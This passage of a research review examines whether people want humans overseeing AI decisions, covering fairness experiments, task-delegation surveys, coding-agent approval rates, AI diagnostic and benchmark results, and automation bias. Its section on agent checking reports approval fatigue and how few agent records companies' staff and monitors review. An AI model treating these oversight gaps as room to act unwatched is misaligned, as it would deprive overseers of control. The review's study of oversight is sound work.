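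Research on courts also suggests that people's acceptance of AI depends on the stage at which it is used. Kleanthous and Kasinidou (2025), in *Legal Affiliates’ Views on Algorithmic Decision-Making*, summarise work by Barysė and Sarel in which people found AI's help more acceptable for gathering information than for choosing or carrying out a decision. However, no experiment described here keeps the amount of human work the same and varies only whether the human or the algorithm decides first, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

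How an organisation describes the human role could matter too. In an online experiment on care planning in Japan, Naomi Aoki (2021) tested whether assurances of human involvement affect trust. The paper's title, as given in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, stresses how important it is for public trust to assure people that "humans are still in the decision loop". Such an assurance puts the human first, whereas the bank in the loan study presented its employee as a backup for the algorithm. The assurance also doesn't specify how much the human does, so people may picture someone reading every file.

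### Appeals and explanations

Appeals affected how people saw the loan decision, although oversight made no detectable difference. Yurrita and colleagues told some participants that Kim could not contest the rejection. A second group read that Kim could object and send new information, which the same system would consider. A third group read that Kim could ask a person who had not been involved in the rejection to make a new decision using the original information.

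The procedure seemed fairer when it allowed an appeal, either to a new person or by sending new information to the same system, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two. Appeals accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. An appeal to a new person is a form of human oversight, so the study does not show that human review is useless. But people seem to have valued the chance to have a mistake corrected, whether by a person or by the system.

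Two results suggested that this chance was not enough. Participants considered the appeal to a new person more ethical, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also thought Kim had little opportunity to be heard, even with an appeal. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated this opportunity −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with an appeal to the same system and −0.65 with an appeal to a new person.

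Part of the effect on procedural fairness also comes from how fairness was measured. One of the seven questions asked whether the decision could be corrected, and an appeal is a way to correct it. Answers to that question changed far more than answers to any other.

Evidence from other studies of appeals is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues, whom Yurrita and colleagues cite, tested several designs for appeals and found that none made people think a decision was fairer. When Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between appeals with different features, participants gave more weight to the type of review and how long it took than to who carried it out.

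Explanations helped more narrowly in the loan study. Some participants learned how much each piece of information had counted in the decision and what Kim would have needed to change to get the loan. They rated the bank's communication with Kim much more highly, but the explanation did little to make the procedure seem fairer, apart from making it seem more consistent.

### Hearings before an AI judge

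Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found broader effects with much larger samples. In September 2020 they asked 1,710 Americans about a man who wanted a refund for a camera, bail before a trial on drug charges, or a shorter sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm decided the case, and the man always lost. The researchers described both decision-makers as highly competent.

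They also varied whether John got a hearing and whether anyone could follow the reasoning behind the decision. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. When the reasoning was easy to follow, the decision-maker used a flowchart that showed how much each factor had counted.

On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. Offering a hearing and giving understandable reasoning each raised ratings by about 0.30 points. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ detectably between the camera case and the manslaughter case, although the first required a decision about facts concerning an object and the second a decision about how much punishment a man deserved.

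In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail case. The table gives average fairness ratings calculated from their published estimates.

| | Human judge | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

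Chen and colleagues write that hearings and understandable decisions reduce the gap between human and AI judges, but this is true only when the AI judge offers them and the human judge does not. Both features helped both kinds of judge. When human and AI judges offered the same procedure, the gap did not shrink, and the slight increases in the gap shown in the table could be due to chance.

An AI judge that held a hearing and explained its decision was seen as about as fair as a human judge who did neither. This comparison is realistic in some settings, because many human decisions involve no hearing and little explanation. A benefits office that now decides claims on paper might seem no less fair if it used an AI system that listened to claimants and explained its decisions. But claimants would probably find the office fairer if a human official listened and explained instead.

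The hearing result is surprising if people think a machine cannot understand them, because participants gave the AI judge credit for listening even though it only analysed a transcript and signs of emotion. About a fifth later misremembered whether John had received a hearing, so the effect on people who pay attention may be larger.

Chen and colleagues also estimated why people found the AI judge less fair. Lower expected accuracy accounted for 29% of the gap and lower expected thoroughness for 27%. The belief that the judge did not understand John's perspective accounted for 12%, and the belief that he had less opportunity to speak for 2%. The researchers infer that the gap could shrink as AI becomes more accurate and people learn that it has.

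This conflicts with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that expected accuracy did not explain the machine's low rating. Their participants thought the human and the machine were about equally accurate, whereas people who read about bail tended to think the human judge was more accurate. Evidence of accuracy might therefore improve AI's ratings in court but do little in areas where people already believe AI is accurate. The estimates for the bail case also rely on assumptions that the researchers could not test, such as that people do not first decide a judge is unfair and then rate its accuracy to match.

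### Choosing between systems

In a conjoint study, people choose between options whose features the researchers vary at random. Unlike rating one procedure at a time, this makes people trade features against each other, so their choices show how much weight they give to each one.

*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) used this method in Britain. People chose between systems for processing immigration visas and local parking permits. Every system combined AI with human administrators, but the systems differed in how much of the work humans did, and in accuracy, cost, transparency, appeals, data sharing and whether a private company was involved.

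More human involvement generally made a system more acceptable, but had less effect on whether people thought it was fair. Accuracy, transparency, lower cost and the option to appeal improved both acceptability and perceived fairness, as did keeping data within the service and excluding private companies. People who wanted a larger human role were therefore also weighing features unrelated to who makes the decision.

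Parking permits were an exception. Respondents preferred more human involvement when administrators had little discretion, but less when they had a lot. They may have worried that officials with such discretion would favour some neighbours over others. Public employees in Nagtegaal's study had similar doubts about managers who set expense allowances. Respondents did not show this pattern for visas, perhaps because an applicant's circumstances matter more in those decisions.

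Horvath and colleagues also expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's weaknesses, but they found little evidence that it did. This fits poorly with the idea that people want a human mainly to catch the AI's mistakes, since a human should then matter most when the AI makes many of them. Respondents may have doubted that administrators would catch the errors, or wanted a human for other reasons.

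A more recent experiment on medical AI similarly asked participants to choose repeatedly between pairs of mock medical visits. The visits differed in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, and how the AI was overseen. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI When Clinicians Still Involved*, a clinician's presence made people 18.4% more likely to choose a visit. AI that performed at least as well as medical specialists had a larger effect. Polls that let people choose both AI and a doctor cannot show this order of priorities.

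### Giving up control for better results

In all these studies, the human is an official, a judge or a doctor. People may feel differently about keeping control themselves. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) tested how much people value their own control when they can get a better result by giving it up.

In each of three experiments, about 210 people compared a human expert with an algorithm. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up to 631.) For the expert and the algorithm separately, the researchers varied how good the result would be and whether participants had the decision made for them or received advice and kept the final say.

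In the first experiment, people imagined investing part of their income, with an expected profit of either 3% or 21%. In the second, they invested a real £1 on the same terms. The third concerned a dating service that matched people with 75% or 95% accuracy. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

| Average preference when the algorithm... | Imagined investment | £1 investment | Dating |
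|---|---|---|---|
| offers the worse result | 2.57 | 3.07 | 2.89 |
| offers the better result | 4.97 | 5.11 | 4.19 |
| makes the decision | 3.49 | no detectable difference | 2.66 |
| leaves the user the final say | 3.99 | no detectable difference | 4.36 |

Profit mattered far more than control in the imagined investment. When people had real money at stake, control made no detectable difference. In dating, control mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

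Whether the adviser was human had little effect by comparison. People showed no significant overall preference for the expert or the algorithm in investing, and only a slight preference for the expert in dating. When the algorithm only suggested a date but the human expert chose one, people clearly preferred the algorithm, with an average of 5.55. Castelo and colleagues had found that people doubt algorithms in matters of taste and feeling, but here those doubts seem to have mattered less than having someone else choose whom to meet.

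The experiments do not show that people value control more in dating than in investing, because the rewards also differed. A profit of 21% is seven times a profit of 3%, while a match that is 95% accurate is only moderately better than one that is 75% accurate. Control might have mattered more to investors choosing between profits of 9% and 11%. The stakes were also low in both experiments. Losing control of £1 matters far less than losing control of a pension, and participants in the dating experiment did not have to go on the date.

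## How much control people keep when they hand work to AI

People who hand their own work to AI can choose how closely to check it, whereas bank customers rarely get to choose how closely a human checks the AI system that assesses their applications. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, can book a trip or edit files on the user's computer. The user can approve every step, look over the result or not check at all. In surveys, most people say they want to share such work with AI, but their behaviour suggests that they often give AI more of it, and check it less closely, than their answers imply.

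### Everyday tasks

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026. All had used AI before, and 54% used language models at least daily, so they knew AI better than most Americans do. Each person read nine short task descriptions, one from each of nine areas of life, and rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

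| Area of life | Example of a task | Average amount wanted from AI (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Booking flights and hotels | 2.40 |
| Communication | Scheduling appointments | 2.37 |
| Learning | Making flashcards and quizzes | 2.26 |
| Household | Finding recipes | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | Cancelling unused subscriptions | 2.07 |
| Work | Preparing expense claims | 1.96 |
| Physical health | Keeping track of medication | 1.95 |
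| Creative work | Drafting stories or articles | 1.93 |
| Mental health | Finding ways to cope with stress | 1.51 |

Average scores for eight of the nine areas are within half a point of each other. Mental health is the exception, with 32% of answers giving AI no part in the task, twice the overall figure of 16%. Answers on personal finance were more divided than the average suggests, with 19% giving AI none of the task and 17% giving it all. Across all areas, 15% of answers gave AI the entire task, so most answers split the work in some way.

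Participants also rated their trust in three ways of getting each task done, on a scale from 1 to 5. They trusted an AI agent least (3.02), and they trusted a human worker (3.41) about as much as a human and AI working together (3.43). In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's government scenarios, by contrast, people thought officials who used an algorithm were fairer than officials who didn't.

Trust in the AI agent was also the best predictor of how much work people would hand over. With other factors held constant, one extra point of trust went with about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they were happy for AI to take the lead in a team, had already used it for the task, or expected to save money. They wanted slightly less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. People can have this worry without doubting AI's ability, and someone who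 enjoys planning a holiday may worry more as AI gets better at it.

Neither concern about privacy nor a person's general attitude to AI made a detectable difference, but both may still matter. For example, someone who suspects a budgeting agent of passing on her bank details may trust it less, and the effect of privacy concerns would not show up in a model that holds trust constant. Trusting AI with a task and wanting AI to do it are also so similar that the survey can't establish that one causes the other.

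### Keeping the last word

Every participant who wanted AI to do at least a little of a task also described how AI should do it. Wheeler and colleagues conclude from these answers that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person keeps control of the important decisions. One participant wanted AI to find suitable appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

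The counts give weaker support to this conclusion than the examples do.

| What people asked for | Share of 2,156 answers |
|---|---|
| Help, suggestions or working together | 66.2% |
| AI to carry out the task or produce the result | 48.0% |
| Both of these | 25.6% |
| A right to review, approve, choose or overrule | 8.8% |

Only the last row measures whether people wanted the final say. A person who asks AI to suggest hotels and then book one has asked for both help and action, but may not want to approve anything. The question did not mention approval, though, and some people probably assumed they could stop their own AI agent, so the 8.8% is best read as a minimum. It also depends on the judgment of one researcher, who classified all the answers and discussed the ambiguous ones with colleagues.

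The answers varied with the task. For support during emotional distress, 92% asked for help or companionship in thinking things through, such as "a sounding board". For scheduling appointments, 77% asked AI to do the job itself, as did 70% for translation. Pew's respondents were more cautious about translation, but they were considering translations of health information.

Some people wanted to check the work afterwards instead of approving it in advance. One participant would let an agent cancel a subscription if it supplied proof of the cancellation, and wanted page numbers and links for everything AI took from a document. Checking afterwards takes the user less time, but it suits only actions the user can reverse or repeat.

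### Workers and their own jobs

People have more at stake when the task is part of their job. For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks they do on a computer, between January and May 2025. Each worker rated only familiar tasks from their own occupation. The researchers also had 52 AI specialists rate what AI could do at the time.

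Workers leaned towards full automation for 46% of the tasks, most often because it would free their time for more valuable work. Tax preparers gave a score of 5 out of 5 to having AI schedule client appointments, while editors gave 1.60 to having it write articles and ticket agents gave 1.50 to having it trace lost baggage. These scores are rough because the tasks averaged fewer than nine ratings each.

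The survey by Wheeler and colleagues also included following up on a lost bag among its travel tasks, and people were more willing to hand over travel than any other area. A passenger just wants the bag back, while the search is part of a ticket agent's job. Workers were less keen to automate tasks that they enjoyed or that made them fear for their jobs, though neither link was strong.

To measure how much of a role people should keep, Shao and colleagues devised a five-level Human Agency Scale.

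| Level | Who does what | Answer that workers chose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | AI handles the task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | AI needs a little human input to do its best | Limited collaboration needed |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone | Moderate collaboration needed |
| H4 | AI needs human input to complete the task | Considerable collaboration needed |
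| H5 | AI cannot work without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration needed |

H3 was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, which the researchers interpret as a wish for equal partnership. But H3 was also the middle of five options, and people with mixed or weak opinions often choose the middle. "Moderate collaboration" could describe either a worker who spends ten minutes correcting a draft or one who shares every decision. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5.

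Workers and specialists chose the same level of human involvement for 27% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level for 47.5% and a lower one for about a quarter. Many of the widest gaps were in occupations that specialists thought AI could largely handle alone. Specialists put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

Shao and colleagues describe this as a gap between the human role workers want and the one specialists consider necessary, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". An accountant who expects AI to misread invoices would say the task needs a lot of human help, even if she would gladly give up the work. Some of the gap must therefore reflect different opinions of AI's ability, and the survey cannot show how much. The specialists were judging the AI of early 2025, so they would probably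 see less need for human involvement today.

The workers also talked about how they imagined using AI in their daily work, and 28% of them voiced a fear, a concern or some other negative feeling. Among those workers, the most common topics were:

- doubts about AI's accuracy, capability or reliability (45%);
- fear of losing their jobs (23%);
- AI's lack of human qualities (16%).

The third group worried about losing the "human touch", creative control and a say in decisions. They made up less than 5% of all workers surveyed, compared with about 13% who doubted AI's reliability. The interview question did not mention fears, so more workers may have shared these concerns without bringing them up.

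Concern about creative control was clearest in the arts, design and media, where workers leaned towards automation for only 17% of tasks. One worker welcomed AI for the tedious parts of the job but said, "No content creation." Like the academic who would let AI pick out key points but not write a lecture, this worker wanted to keep doing the part of the job that felt like a personal contribution.

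### How little control is enough

People sometimes need very little control over an algorithm before they will use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its predictions.

Participants predicted how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and accurate predictions earned them a bonus. They could use a statistical model, but they knew its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points. The bonus was up to $5 in the first study, run in a university laboratory, and up to 50 cents in the second, run online.

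| What people could change if they chose the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| *First study* | |
| Nothing | 32% |
| Half of its predictions, by any amount | 73% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 points | 76% |
| *Second study* | |
| Nothing | 47% |
| Every prediction, by up to 10 points | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 5 points | 71% |
| Every prediction, by up to 2 points | 68% |

Adjusting a prediction by two points can do little to correct a model that is typically wrong by 17.5, so the two-point limit should have put many people off if they wanted control mainly to fix mistakes. People also did not use all the control they had. Those who could change predictions by up to 10 points changed them by an average of 5, and those who could change them by up to 2 points changed them by an average of 1.3. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome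 but do not particularly want more of it.

Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate predictions and earned more, because more of them used it. In a third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

If two points of control are almost as persuasive as ten, an organisation could win acceptance for an AI system by giving people oversight that changes almost nothing. We don't know how far this result extends to more serious decisions, since participants were predicting strangers' test scores for a small bonus. Control also matters less in some settings. Schaap and colleagues found that it made no detectable difference to people investing a real £1.

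### Using AI more than people say they would

Stated preferences can be a poor guide even to simple behaviour. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) gave 498 Americans four short tasks each, such as summarising a paragraph or finding a spelling mistake, with a chatbot available below the answer box. A separate group read the tasks and said whether they would rather do them alone or with AI.

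| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easy versions | 20% | 38% |
| Harder versions | 46% | 57% |
| All tasks | 33% | 47% |

On five of the tasks, including adding 27 and 56, an average of 2% said they would use AI, but between 21% and 54% did. The easy tasks are very routine, and every task took less than five minutes. The experiment therefore shows how readily people hand small chores to AI, but it is weak evidence of whether someone who rejects an AI therapist would end up using one.

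The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent the chatbot even one message as using AI, including people who were only curious or checking an answer. Participants were also doing low-stakes paid online work, with the chatbot right in front of them. The researchers compared two groups, so they cannot tell whether individual participants used AI more than they themselves had expected to.

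Mistaken beliefs about speed probably contributed. In a second study, people expected AI to save 56 seconds per task, but it saved about 8, and that saving could be due to chance. On the easy tasks, people who used AI took 10 seconds longer than those who worked alone. Participants using the chatbot copied 41% of their messages from the instructions, so they often passed on the whole task without adding anything.

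A third study found that using AI leads to more use. People who did two tasks with the chatbot chose it for 45% of the next tasks, compared with 28% for people who did the first two themselves. Such a habit could gradually reduce how much people do themselves without their ever deciding to give up control. However, the study measured the effect only within one session.

People may also describe their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. The AI company Anthropic had its chatbot, Claude, interview 1,250 professionals about their work. Of these, 65% said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them (Anthropic, 2025). In the company's records of conversations with Claude, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. However, the professionals and the Claude users were different people, and the records don't show whether users later rewrote what Claude produced.

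The interviews contain clearer evidence that people gave up some control while still wanting to keep it. All 125 creative professionals in the sample said they wanted to remain in control of their work, yet many described moments when AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician hated to admit that software had most of the control.

In some occupations, people use AI less than their stated wishes would suggest. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in the survey by Shao and colleagues accounted for only 1.26% of Claude's use around the start of 2025. Some of these occupations may employ few people, and some employers may not allow chatbots.

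### How often people check AI agents

Coding agents provide the best records of how people use their control, because many ask permission before they act. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users to approve commands before it ran them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for upcoming work.

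Users may therefore care more about what an agent sets out to do than about each step it takes. Most commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands without reading them, but it said so while explaining its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point started a session this way or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, helps explain why. In 80 of the reports, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make clear what the command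 would do. A short command can start a long program, so someone who sees only the command has little basis for refusing it.

These reports cannot show how common such problems are among all users. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider this pattern, known as "approval fatigue", a central weakness of this kind of oversight.

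Experienced users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. New users interrupted it at about 5% of steps, and the experienced group at about 9%. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. People who were comfortable with less control from the start may also have been more likely to keep using the agent.

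In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves, which was the default before the change.

All these figures come from people who use AI to write software, many of whom can test the result or restore an earlier version. People whose agents send emails or pay bills may check more carefully, but there are few comparable records for everyday tasks.

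AI companies review very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses Anthropic's published figures to estimate that the company's staff read at most about one in a million records of agent activity. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records a week, and people review about 50 of those. For OpenAI, the paper estimates that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of internal coding work are sent for review.

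## How the beliefs compare with what AI systems and human reviewers do

Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems do well at many tasks that nobody can reduce to rules, although they still make strange mistakes on some very easy ones. This contradicts much of the assumption, common among people who want a human to oversee AI, that AI fails once a task stops being routine. These people also often assume that a human reviewer will notice when AI fails, but reviewers miss many of its mistakes and sometimes overturn correct answers.

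### Diagnosing unusual illnesses

Medical diagnosis is a standard example of a non-routine task. In a 2025 YouGov poll, about twice as many Americans said AI was worse at it than professionals as said it was better. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study that tested a diagnostic system on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Science* published the study in October 2026. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the cases as highly unusual and confusing.

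The system started each case without a complete summary. It simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history and which tests to order. After each result, it updates its list of possible illnesses and decides whether to order another test. General physicians worked through the same simulated cases.

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's AI system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of complex cases. Physicians did so in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

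Here the system did about equally well on ordinary and unusual cases, although many people expect AI to handle only the ordinary ones. The physicians did worse on the unusual cases. A likely reason for the difference is that a general physician sees few rare illnesses in a career, whereas an AI model has learned from written descriptions of a great many.

The comparison was still somewhat unfair to the physicians. When Microsoft published an earlier version of the research in 2025, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that its 21 physicians had worked without textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues. The new study partly addresses this objection. Access to references raised the physicians' score by 14 points, which still left it at less than half the system's. But the physicians again worked alone, whereas a doctor with a baffling patient would normally call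 a specialist, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists.

Simulated cases also cannot show whether patients would recover better. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

A study of emergency room cases found a smaller gap. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model, working from patients' profiles and histories, gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The study had only 76 cases, so the difference is about nine patients. AI can probably match general physicians at diagnosing patients from their records, but the size of any advantage in a real hospital is uncertain.

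### Mathematical proofs and research tasks

Proving a new theorem fits the economists' definition of non-routine work even better than diagnosis does, because nobody can list the steps of a proof before it is found. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two recent examples, both checked by computer. One is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The other is a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

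These proofs show that AI can do non-routine work in the economists' sense, but they are weaker evidence against the public's version of the belief. Swiss participants favoured AI for data-heavy computer work and for tasks with objective answers, so they might not be surprised that it can do mathematics. Someone could accept that AI proves theorems and still expect it to mishandle a custody dispute. An AI system can also fail at a proof thousands of times without harming anyone, which isn't possible with custody rulings because even a judge's first attempt affects a child.

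AI also makes mistakes in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Errors in a job evaluation are much harder to establish than errors in a mathematical argument, which mathematicians can confirm.

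OpenAI's own research suggests that AI performs less well on everyday work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often agents complete, without human help, the tasks its researchers give them.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

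Agents therefore still needed help or failed on more than half of these tasks. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they gave to agents, so better AI may not account for all of the improvement.

Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring AI models' training for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The public would probably have predicted the reverse, since people rank programming among the tasks best suited to AI, while watching for problems sounds more like it requires judgment. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, though, and specialised code at an AI company is much harder to write than most software.

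These reports give some support to the belief that AI lacks judgment. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that agents rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgment in interviews for the November report.

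But a company may keep people in charge of planning because it wants control, even if agents could do it. The same researchers said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training the company's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better at coming up with ideas.

### Strange mistakes on easy questions

Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested AI on questions that most people can answer in about a minute. The tasks include counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam, reordering letters, and spotting a false premise. The researchers wrote 136 questions, kept only those that at least three of four people had solved, and added three close variants of each, such as the same puzzle with different names. They also chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong.

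Eighteen models then answered every version six times. The table shows average scores for the five best models and for the best and worst of the 18.

| What counts as success | Best model | Average of top five | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer to one question | 98% | 97% | 69% |
| Four correct answers in a row to one question | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Four correct answers in a row to all four versions | 92% | 86% | 19% |

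The last row requires 16 correct answers, so even a small chance of error on each one greatly lowers the score. This measure is useful for an office that wants to automate thousands of decisions, because an AI system that is right 97% of the time would still get 300 of 10,000 cases wrong.

The people who tried the 136 original questions got 91% right. On a single try, the best models did better than the average person, even though the researchers had chosen the questions because AI got them wrong. No person had to answer 16 times, so the 86% has no human equivalent in the study. If people's mistakes were random, someone who is right 91% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about a fifth of the time. The results are a reason to expect AI to fail occasionally, but not to assume that a person would be more consistent.

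About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their positions. Economists in 2003 classed seeing as non-routine, so this weakness fits their view. But it has little to do with emotion or personal judgment, which most people have in mind when they want a human.

One kind of mistake does resemble what people fear, which is that AI will treat an unusual patient or job applicant as a typical one. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored what had changed. For example, a well-known riddle asks how to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat too small for all of them. If someone changed the riddle so that the boat had room for everything, a model making this mistake would still describe several trips.

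Such mistakes made up less than 1% of all answers from the 18 models. That figure understates the risk in cases that look misleadingly like common ones, because many of the test's questions had no familiar version that a model could confuse them with. It is also unclear how often a model would ignore an unusual detail in a mortgage application, where the stakes are higher but the detail may be easier to notice.

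### Emotional cases and cases with no agreed answer

All of these tests rely on answers that researchers can mark as right or wrong, so they leave out many of the decisions for which people most want a human, such as how to divide a family's property or whether a prisoner deserves parole. A diagnostic test can show whether the system identified a rare cancer, but not whether it would help a patient decide if another round of treatment is worth it. *Humanity's First Exam* includes questions about sarcasm and implied meaning, but they make up only three of its 136 sets.

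Evidence on emotional cases comes from smaller studies of older models. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. The model's decisions were strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Instructions meant to make the model decide more like a human judge did not work.

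This result fits the common belief that AI follows rules and ignores feelings. It counts as a failure only if judges should put sympathy before consistency. The study used one case and a model from 2024, so it cannot show how current systems would decide a divorce or a parole hearing.

In therapy, the evidence is more encouraging for AI. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) followed 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Half could use a specially designed chatbot called Therabot for four weeks, while the others waited for access. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group, and its members rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

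The trial contradicts the view that AI without feelings cannot help people in distress. It does not show that AI is as good as a therapist, because the comparison group received no treatment. The research team also monitored conversations in case of danger, a safeguard that most people who talk to a general chatbot about their problems do not have.

Evidence is scarcest for decisions that are both personal and disputed. No study described here compares AI with experienced officials on decisions such as contested custody cases, and such a study would be hard to design when officials disagree about the right outcome. People who expect AI to do badly at these decisions may be right, but current tests give little reason for confidence either way.

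### Automation bias

Having a person check AI's work is an obvious safeguard against its mistakes, but the main obstacle is automation bias. This bias can lead a caseworker to approve a wrong recommendation even though the file contradicts it, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

Even diligent reviewers can show automation bias. A reviewer with 80 files to read before lunch has good reason to concentrate on the ones that look suspicious. After a long run of correct answers, people also learn that checking rarely finds a mistake, so the mistakes a better system still makes can be harder to catch. This may partly explain why users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run commands.

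Wrong AI suggestions make even experienced reviewers less accurate, though they affect inexperienced reviewers more. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

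People can also err by ignoring AI that is right. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, note that earlier research has found people both avoiding useful algorithms and accepting wrong recommendations.

### When a person and AI do worse together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI systems together did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Most people would expect the combination to do better than either alone.

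The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Working together improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI's performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI's advice.

A human reviewer can add more mistakes than they correct. If an AI system decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong, a reviewer who spots half of the mistakes corrects 50 claims. But if the reviewer also overturns 6% of the 900 correct decisions, that adds 54 new mistakes, leaving 104 wrong decisions instead of the original 100.

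Improving on the system's results gets harder for a reviewer as the system becomes more accurate. If the system made only 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who caught half of them would correct ten. To improve the results overall, the reviewer could wrongly overturn at most nine of the 980 correct decisions, or less than 1%.

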